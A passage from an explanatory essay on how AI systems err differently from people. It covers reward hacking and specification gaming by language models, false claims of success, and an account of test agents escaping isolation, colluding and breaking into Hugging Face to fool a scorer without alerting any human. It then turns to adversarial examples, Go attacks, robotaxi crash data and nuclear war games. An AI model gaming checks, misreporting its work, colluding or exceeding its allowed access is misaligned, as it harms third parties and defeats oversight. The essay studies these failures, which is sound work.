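| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

With so few runs, the differences between these figures could be due to chance, but clearer wording did not solve the problem. The Alzheimer's result is the most worrying, although METR thinks the model could probably tell that the scenario was made up.

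A smaller independent check, *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, also found that o3 was the most prone to this behaviour of the five models tested, and that it often did it even when the prompt forbade it. Newer models still do it. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of catastrophe from AI, lists cases from 2026. In one, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Rogero also cites a Transluce study that checked real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring, and rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

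It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, though each found an exception in one company's models, and a third that found the opposite. The results also depend on what counts as cheating. METR often saw o3 write code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were on the computer. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it is unclear whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating.

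METR considered the cheating it saw in 2025 fairly harmless. The models described their tricks openly, and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. The cheating that led to an attack on another company a year later was far more serious.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and was told that any other route would count as a failure. Over the following days, hundreds of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

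OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records over six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

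The trouble began with tasks that had no honest solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had found another way to get the right answers. They did not simply submit these answers, because they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. Instead, the agents tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort.

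METR used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. About 60% seemed mainly interested in the scorer and 30% in solutions. METR did not check these classifications carefully, and the two motives are often hard to separate.

OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents expected. As far as METR could tell, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. They were trying to satisfy a scorer they had inferred from a published paper about the test, and they never found a general way to fool it during the period METR studied.

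In many reasoning traces, agents described the attack as outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but concluded: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Across all the transcripts, METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Nothing in METR's account suggests hostility towards Hugging Face, which fits Sienicki and Sienicki's argument that AI can cause harm without wishing to.

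These agents already had the answers to the exam. They attacked a company to find out how the exam would be marked, even though that company had not set it. An investigator who suspected cheating would normally look for stolen answers instead. Parts of the episode are very familiar, since people do conspire to cheat and go along with their peers, but few people would expect hundreds of candidates to join a serious crime within hours for a test score.

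METR had too many transcripts to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR reports that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and METR could not rule out deliberate deception. The evidence about motives is therefore weaker than the evidence about the attack's scale, which comes largely from the messages themselves.

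### What causes the cheating?

#### Missing emotion

A person in the agents' position might have stopped out of fear or guilt. METR's human test-takers seem to support this. They earned more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated as the models did. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR says they did on rare occasions. They also risked losing their pay or reputation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of emotion.

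Other evidence counts against missing emotion as the main cause. The Volkswagen engineers presumably had normal feelings and cheated anyway. In Anthropic's steering experiments, strengthening a model's internal pattern for desperation made the model cheat more. Missing emotion also cannot easily explain why some models cheat much more than others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested several companies' models in eight settings and found the most specification gaming in Grok 4 and the least in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Emotion might still restrain cheating, and weaker restraint would matter more in a system that had some other reason to cheat.

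#### A badly specified objective

This fully explains the evolved cheats. The score was those programs' only source of information about what people wanted, and a better score usually meant better behaviour.

It explains only part of what language models do. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, the model has to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The checking program tests only whether the answer is in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that program and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. Telling models not to exploit particular features of a task, or giving them an honest way to give up, greatly reduced such behaviour but did not end it. ExploitGym's instructions also stated the relevant limit clearly. The impossible tasks gave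 the agents a reason to break that limit, although a person given an impossible task can always report that it is impossible.

#### Training that rewarded cheating

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned a high reward more likely. If cheating sometimes earns a high reward, the model will learn to cheat. METR points out that its tests give models no reward, so the cheating it sees must come from habits the models already have. METR thinks they probably picked up these habits in training on similar tasks with automatic scoring.

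Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this idea on four pairs of models with publicly available weights. Each pair consisted of a model and the same model after further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, including mathematics and programming. The further training increased specification gaming in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in programming settings and 43% in the others, as one would expect if the models had learned the habit largely on programming tasks.

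This is the best evidence on causes so far, because it compares each model with an earlier version of itself. But some of the earlier models were too weak to cheat in the more complicated settings, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability. The researchers also didn't examine whether training had rewarded cheating, and honest practice at getting high scores might have had the same effect.

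In a further comparison, all six models cheated more often with high reasoning effort than with low, though for three of them the difference could be due to chance. This suggests that cheating is not merely an impulse that more reasoning would correct.

Rogero cites more direct evidence from Anthropic, which found that a model that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. He also describes a harmless but odd case in which OpenAI trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, using another model to score its replies. The scoring model happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning them excessively. Nobody had asked for this, and it is hard to explain except through the reward.

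The evidence on the Hugging Face attack is suggestive. According to an OpenAI presentation that both Rogero and METR cite, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Rogero says that training continued after OpenAI found and fixed the problem in early July, and that this reinforced the behaviour. He may be right, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which does not fit the idea that each agent was simply maximising its own score. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took that risk.

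#### Imitation of human cheating

Language models may have learned to cheat from people, since their training text includes exam scandals, tax avoidance and instructions for breaking into computers. This could explain why the models in Nishimura-Gasparian's pairs already gamed some tasks before their further training. It could also explain why so much of the cheating resembles human cheating, such as when sales staff record invalid sales to meet a quota.

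Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because Krcah's creatures had no human examples to copy. It also doesn't explain why cheating increased after the further training, since both models in a pair had started from the same human text. Imitation may mainly supply methods that later training makes more or less likely.

#### People game targets too

Lehman and colleagues compare the evolved cheats with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become worse when people try to maximise it. Volkswagen's cheat went undetected for years. So specification gaming does not require a mind very different from ours, and organisations already have experience detecting some forms of it.

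Models differ from people partly in degree. A company may have a few employees willing to falsify a test, while thousands of copies of one model may all be willing to do it. A model can also try far more possible loopholes than a person has patience for. The bug calculation applies to both people and models, but a person is more likely to stop near the top of the table.

#### How to tell the causes apart

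These explanations can all be partly true, and a single incident is consistent with several of them. An experiment could separate them by training copies of one model in different ways and then testing them all on new tasks with clear instructions:

- **Rewarded cheating:** train some copies on tasks with loopholes and others on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. If only the first group cheats more afterwards, rewarded cheating is the cause. If both do, the pressure to score highly may be enough.
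- **Imitation:** remove accounts of cheating from the text used in early training. Cheating should then be rarer even before any reinforcement learning.
- **Missing emotion:** keep the training the same and strengthen or weaken the model's internal patterns for guilt and fear. If a lack of emotion is the cause, strengthening them should reduce cheating across many kinds of task.
- **A badly specified objective:** state the forbidden methods and offer an honest way to give up. Any cheating that remains needs another explanation.

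Only the last of these is easy for outsiders, since the others require control over a model's training or access to its internal workings. After the July incident, METR called for outside researchers to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

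## How do machine errors differ from human errors?

Many AI failures are mistakes rather than cheating or clever plans, and the damage depends on whether anyone notices. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people will often miss these errors because institutions designed their checks around human mistakes. For example, casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards.

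These checks work because human errors follow familiar patterns. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. People make more mistakes when tired or distracted, and they often admit when they don't know a subject. Schneier and Sanders claim that language models' errors lack such signs. A model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to say that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds equally confident either way.

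Their claim that the errors come at seemingly random times needs qualifying, because on at least one task the errors follow a pattern, though one unfamiliar to people. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested how well six models, including GPT-5.4, could follow paths through an image and report a sequence of colours. It ran each model three times on every image. A model that failed on an image once tended to fail on it again, and when two runs on the same image both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42–74% of the time, although a great many wrong sequences were possible.

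This matters for one of the remedies Schneier and Sanders suggest, which is to ask a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different words and combine the answers. The repetition would annoy a person but not a machine. Combining answers should remove errors that vary between attempts, but it will do less about errors the model repeats, and may even make them look well supported.

Schneier and Sanders also acknowledge that people share some of the models' odd behavior. Small changes in wording affect people's answers to opinion polls as well as models' answers to prompts. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as pretending that a request is a joke, also work on people. Other tricks would not, such as drawing words as pictures made of keyboard characters, which one group used to get a model to answer dangerous questions.

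### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence, though people often draw that conclusion. The paper defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and argues that there are too many kinds of goals and environments for any single scale to rank every system. AI systems are likely to have what it calls strange intelligence, a combination of abilities unlike the familiar human one. Such systems are far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others that look easier, sometimes within the same subject.

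On this view, a classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but we can learn little about its other abilities from that mistake alone. Optical illusions fool people too, and we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence. Likewise, a high IQ test score may indicate wider abilities in a person, but we can't assume that it does in a machine.

This argument about how to judge ability also has a worrying consequence for safety. An examiner who watches a trainee doctor diagnose a rare disease can assume that she knows left from right, but someone evaluating a machine has to test both. An error's strangeness also doesn't always excuse it. One absurd error may be an isolated gap, but a system that makes hundreds of them is unreliable, even if the rest of its work is brilliant. Researchers need to count the errors and see where they occur to tell these cases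 apart.

### Measuring the difference

Two systems that are each right 90% of the time may fail on the same cases or on completely different ones. Error consistency measures which it is. Researchers give both systems the same questions and count how often they agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. They then correct for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

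If two systems are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%. If they actually agree on 90% of cases, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In a test of 100 questions, each system makes ten errors, and the possibilities look like this:

| Errors in common | Observed agreement | κ |
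|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced the measure to machine vision in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). They found that image-recognition networks tended to fail on the same images as each other, and people on the same images as other people, but the overlap between networks and people was little better than chance. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of this gap to large differences in accuracy between networks and people. The errors of newer vision models are somewhat closer to those of people. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested models on heavily distorted images, reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 for models compared with people.

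In the most current comparison, *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models had to identify 80 black silhouettes as one of 16 things, such as a bear, an oven or a truck. Ten people had done the same task, and pairs of them had an average error consistency (κ) of 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these also matched the human level of error consistency, with Claude Opus 4.6 the closest to human. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of the human figure.

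Part of that shortfall may be arithmetic. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its error consistency with people has to approach 0. For example, a person might be right 72% of the time, about the average in the silhouette test, and a model 95% of the time. Even if the person missed every image that the model missed, they would disagree on 23% of images and κ would be only 0.24. Athreya and Malladi treat accuracy and error consistency as free to vary independently, which is only roughly true. Safak's solution, described in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), is to rescale κ between the lowest and highest values that the two accuracies allow.

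The four exceptions show that a machine can be more accurate than people and still tend to err on the same images. But this result comes from a single task with 80 images, and models that grouped objects or colours as people do on one of Athreya and Malladi's tasks often failed to do so on another. The ten observers also varied a great deal among themselves, with κ ranging from 0.15 for the least similar pair to 0.81 for the most similar. And κ ignores what the wrong answer was, so if a person mistakes a bear for a dog and a model mistakes it for an oven, that counts as agreement.

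### Adversarial examples

Some machine errors appear only when someone deliberately looks for them. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a system give the wrong answer. For an image classifier, the attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would favour the wrong label, then adjusts all the pixels accordingly.

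Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" depends on 10,000 pixels, and changing any pixel by one brightness level out of 256 moves the score by 0.01. An attacker who shifts every pixel by one level in the harmful direction moves the score by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by only √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why developers can test a classifier on many grainy photographs without finding this weakness.

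One reading of such failures, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that classifiers never learned the concepts behind their labels and had merely put up a convincing front. Ilyas and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They tested it as follows:

1. They altered ordinary photographs very slightly, so that a trained network mistook each one for something else, chosen at random. A picture of a dog might now register as a cat.
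2. They relabelled each photograph with the network's mistaken answer. To a person, the labels now looked wrong.
3. They trained a new network on these photographs alone.
4. They tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new network was right about 63% of the time on a set with ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. It would have learned nothing useful from meaningless alterations, so the invisible changes to the dog must have contained real evidence of "cat", of a kind that also occurs in photographs of cats. The original network had learned to use patterns that predict the label but that people don't perceive.

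Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a fooled classifier is responding reasonably, by an alien process. Calling the response reasonable is generous, because the patterns are useful only as long as nobody tampers with them, and an attacker can do so invisibly. But the experiment does explain where the errors come from. Developers rewarded the network for correct labels without specifying which evidence to use, so it used whatever evidence produced correct labels, much as Thompson's evolved circuit used interference between its cells.

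### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Programs that learn by self-play can also be vulnerable to such attacks, even though they train against a strong opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that learns largely by self-play. They used a fixed copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. The attacking program won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level, but human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

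The attack exploits a mistake KataGo makes with stones arranged in a ring. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a closed loop. The attacker then gradually surrounds the loop from the outside. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses all the stones at once. A competent human player would see the danger many moves earlier. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs.

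Self-play probably contributed to the weakness. A copy of KataGo misjudges rings in the same way as KataGo does, so it would seldom attack one, and training would rarely correct the mistake. The program's rating didn't reveal the weakness either, because it was based mostly on games against similar programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Some of them stopped the attacks that were already known. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program:

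| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Add positions from known attacks to the training | 91% |
| Alternate between training new attackers and retraining the program against them | 81% |
| Replace the neural network with one of a different design | 78% |

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. A human expert who lost this way would probably understand the trick and watch for rings of any shape, whereas the retrained programs seem to have learned to avoid only particular versions of it. Changing the network's design did not remove the weakness, so the fault probably lies more in how such programs learn than in how their networks are built. Go is a favourable case for defenders because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the researchers knew what kind of attack to expect.

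### Different models, same mistakes

People often guard against error by asking for a second opinion, which helps only if the second adviser makes different mistakes. Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time and a user takes the majority answer. The majority will be wrong in 2.8% of cases if the models' errors are independent, but in 10% if they all make the same errors. In the second case, the user gets no more accuracy than from a single model, and the models' agreement provides false reassurance.

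Measurements suggest that language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-assessment task, and found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models. More accurate models had more errors in common, so shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve.

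*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result in newer models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If these fairly accurate models had made unrelated errors, the vote should easily have beaten the best model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak evidence that the group collectively knows the answer, as the study suggests. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time.

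Such percentages depend heavily on the denominator. Suppose two models each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong. They both miss 12 of the same questions, and give the same wrong answer to nine of those. They agree on 9/12 = 75% of their shared failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides by the number of questions that at least one model got wrong, which here gives 9/28 = 32%. The first figure measures how similar the models are when both fail. The second is more useful for estimating how often one model would catch the other's mistakes.

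Different models can also give the same wrong answer confidently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult questions. On six questions, all four models were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it consistently when asked again. The sample is small, and one comparison, with only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant. Some of the questions may also be faulty, in which case models that agreed on a correct answer would have been marked wrong.

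Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so it is not surprising that they share misconceptions. People share them too, as Lenat's rivals did when they nearly all built the same kind of fleet. Even if hospitals chose kidney patients with models from different companies, every hospital might still turn down the same patients. Shared misconceptions also affect safety checks in which one model monitors another. METR had to analyse the Hugging Face attack with a model whose copies had taken part in it, and a different company's model might have had some of the same blind spots.

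### Robotaxis and human drivers

Every car in a robotaxi fleet can run the same software, so one fault may affect thousands of vehicles. Robotaxis also provide the largest body of evidence on how a machine's errors compare with people's outside the laboratory. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares their crashes with police records for human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas:

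| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These are the company's own figures, and they depend on adjustments, such as raising the human injury rate to allow for crashes that drivers never report to the police. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, broadly supports them. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but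 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than people's.

The types of crash also differ. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate over the same mileage. It had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

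In rear-end collisions involving a robotaxi, the other vehicle is usually the one that hits it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal crash reports from all American operators with a national sample of human crashes. In the more serious rear-end collisions, another vehicle struck the driverless car about eight times as often as the reverse, while for human drivers the two are equally common. The difference seems to arise because robotaxis rarely hit the vehicle ahead, rather than because they brake in ways that following drivers don't expect. The abstract of the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, puts Waymo's rate of being hit from behind 40% below that of human drivers.

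Jang's method itself produced a machine error. He used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the written reports that operators submit. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Although Jang had instructed it to rely only on the point of contact, it tended to follow the operator's account. He therefore based his rear-end figures on the structured records instead.

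#### Failures that people rarely show

The best-known robotaxi failure happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which would have been sensible after a minor collision, but she was trapped underneath and it dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers investigating for Cruise later found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and failed to keep track of her position.

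The human driver fled, a familiar kind of failure that laws and police procedures already address. A driver who stayed would almost certainly have known that someone might be under the car and would have got out to look. A driving test would be unlikely to check for this knowledge. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

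Waymo's driverless cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 illegal passes by Waymo cars, and that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software fix, but the violations continued. Late in 2026, federal regulators began to investigate whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

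Human drivers illegally pass school buses too, but Waymo's robotaxis did it in an unusual way. Regulators describe cars that slowed or stopped for the bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop sign was out. In one case, a student was still in the road, according to a lawyer quoted in Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). When a person stops for a school bus, others can reasonably assume the driver understands why, and a child might step out on that assumption. Waymo says that nobody was hit and that its cars handle school buses better than people do. That may be true, but the company gave no rate for human drivers to compare against.

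Some accidents that attract attention are ordinary. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, and she had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If the model is right, the car did better than a person would have.

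#### What the totals leave out

The school-bus violations don't affect the crash rates because none led to a collision. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that such overall figures can work as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. The figures also cover only Waymo, the one company that publishes its driverless miles. Operators must report crashes but not mileage, so the IIHS could not calculate a rate for Cruise.

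The human average is also an easier standard to beat than it may appear, since it includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars without automatic braking. Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

The injury figures include strange failures that hurt people. A pedestrian dragged by a robotaxi counts as an injury, just as one hit by a drunk driver does. At 0.67 per million miles, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. Even if all 182 were of a kind that no person would cause, far fewer people would have been hurt than with human drivers.

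That comparison applies to the software and streets the data came from. Waymo keeps updating its software and adding new cities, and an update can introduce a fault to the whole fleet, which has no equivalent among human drivers. A low injury rate over past miles is good evidence that such faults have been rare or mild so far, but much weaker evidence about a fault in the next update, especially one that appears only in a situation as uncommon as a person trapped under the car.

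## What happens when such systems compete in war games and markets?

Unlike a robotaxi, a system in a war or market faces opponents who are trying to beat it and who respond to whatever it does. A strategy that is harmless when one program uses it can therefore do serious damage when two programs use it against each other. In the best-known experiment with competing systems, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers.

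### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. One imaginary state had more nuclear warheads and the other had a much larger army, roughly as the United States and the Soviet Union did around 1960. Each turn had four stages:

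1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicted what the opponent would do next.
3. It announced what it intended to do (its signal) and privately chose what it would really do (its action).
4. The simulation revealed both actions at once, and the side that had escalated further gained territory.

The models could choose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000, which the models did not see. The larger the gap between the two sides' numbers, the more territory changed hands. A side won outright if it got five points ahead, and otherwise the side that was ahead when time ran out won.

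The percentages below are shares of each model's 14 appearances, where a game against itself counts as two appearances. Tactical use means nuclear strikes on military targets. The last two columns leave out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat to destroy cities | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
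| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of these, even when it was losing, though losing models sometimes fought less fiercely. The mildest action a model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up about 7% of choices.

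GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level far more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it did so in one of six appearances and lost to every other model. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it did so all eight times. Anyone who had tested it only in the open-ended games would therefore have thought it safe. In one game with a deadline, whichever side held more territory after turn 15 would win all the mining rights in the disputed area. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, launched a tactical strike and won. The deadline may not fully explain the difference, because some of these scenarios also threatened the state with destruction, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

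Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as choices. To imitate the confusion of war, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war, once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions how much this rule shaped the results and the headlines. The rule only made actions more extreme, whereas real orders also get lost or are ignored. The chance of an accident also rose, from 5% to 15%, as the model's own estimate of the risk of miscalculation increased.

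Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. Opponents usually mistook accidents for aggression, as people often do.

The models also used their signals to mislead. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once a crisis was approaching nuclear use, it went further than announced in 70% of cases. Its opponents could see this in the record but failed to adjust. Opponents backed down after only 27% of the 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). Anger may make a person's threats believable because it is hard to fake, but these models had no equivalent and had to rely on their records.

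### What the "95%" counts

Press reports usually said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The paper uses that figure for two different things. In its results, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert. In a later passage on the taboo against nuclear weapons, it is the share of games with tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the figure for signalling in its headline and quotes Payne giving it for tactical use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the count for tactical use as 20 games out of 21.

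That figure can be higher than each model's own because a game counts if either side reached the tactical level. The percentages in the table correspond to 12, 11 and 9 appearances, a total of 32 out of 42. For example, both sides could have reached it in 12 games and only one side in eight.

It is less clear that a nuclear weapon went off in all 20. Payne counts any action numbered 450 or higher as tactical use, but two of those actions, 850 and 950, are only threats against cities, and no weapon is fired. Claude once described action 850 as "staying below actual nuclear use". Accidents could also push a model past 450, and Payne separates accidents from choices only for all-out war. The models were very willing to escalate, but the 95% figure doesn't measure how often they deliberately fired a nuclear weapon.

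### Do the models escalate because they feel no horror?

*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the models showed "little sense of horror or revulsion" at the prospect of all-out nuclear war. Payne suggests that the taboo on nuclear weapons may rest partly on fear, which the models lack. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes the security researcher Tong Zhao, who thinks the problem may be more basic because models may not understand the stakes the way people do.

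However, the game gave the models good reasons to escalate. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, so a concession lost ground unless the opponent conceded at least as much. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after someone had reached the tactical level, which rewarded players for reaching it. If only one side launched an all-out attack, that side could win, and no player had to live with the aftermath. In one scenario, the leaders read in their briefing that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". The models effectively pursued territory, a proxy objective that left out nearly everything people fear about nuclear war.

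League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that whether AI players escalated depended heavily on their objective. They put the players in charge of two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute and let them set their own aims. The players found ways to avoid war, even in a second version where one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons. Presumably the models were equally unafraid in all three versions, so a lack of fear can't explain why their behavior changed. It might still explain why nothing held them back once they had a reason to escalate. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they don't claim to know why their results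 differed from Payne's.

Panda and Reddie, who study nuclear policy and wargaming, attribute the models' escalation to their training text (*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, 2026). They point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make their threats believable. Private doubts rarely get published. A model trained on this writing would sound like a 1960s strategist whether or not it had emotions.

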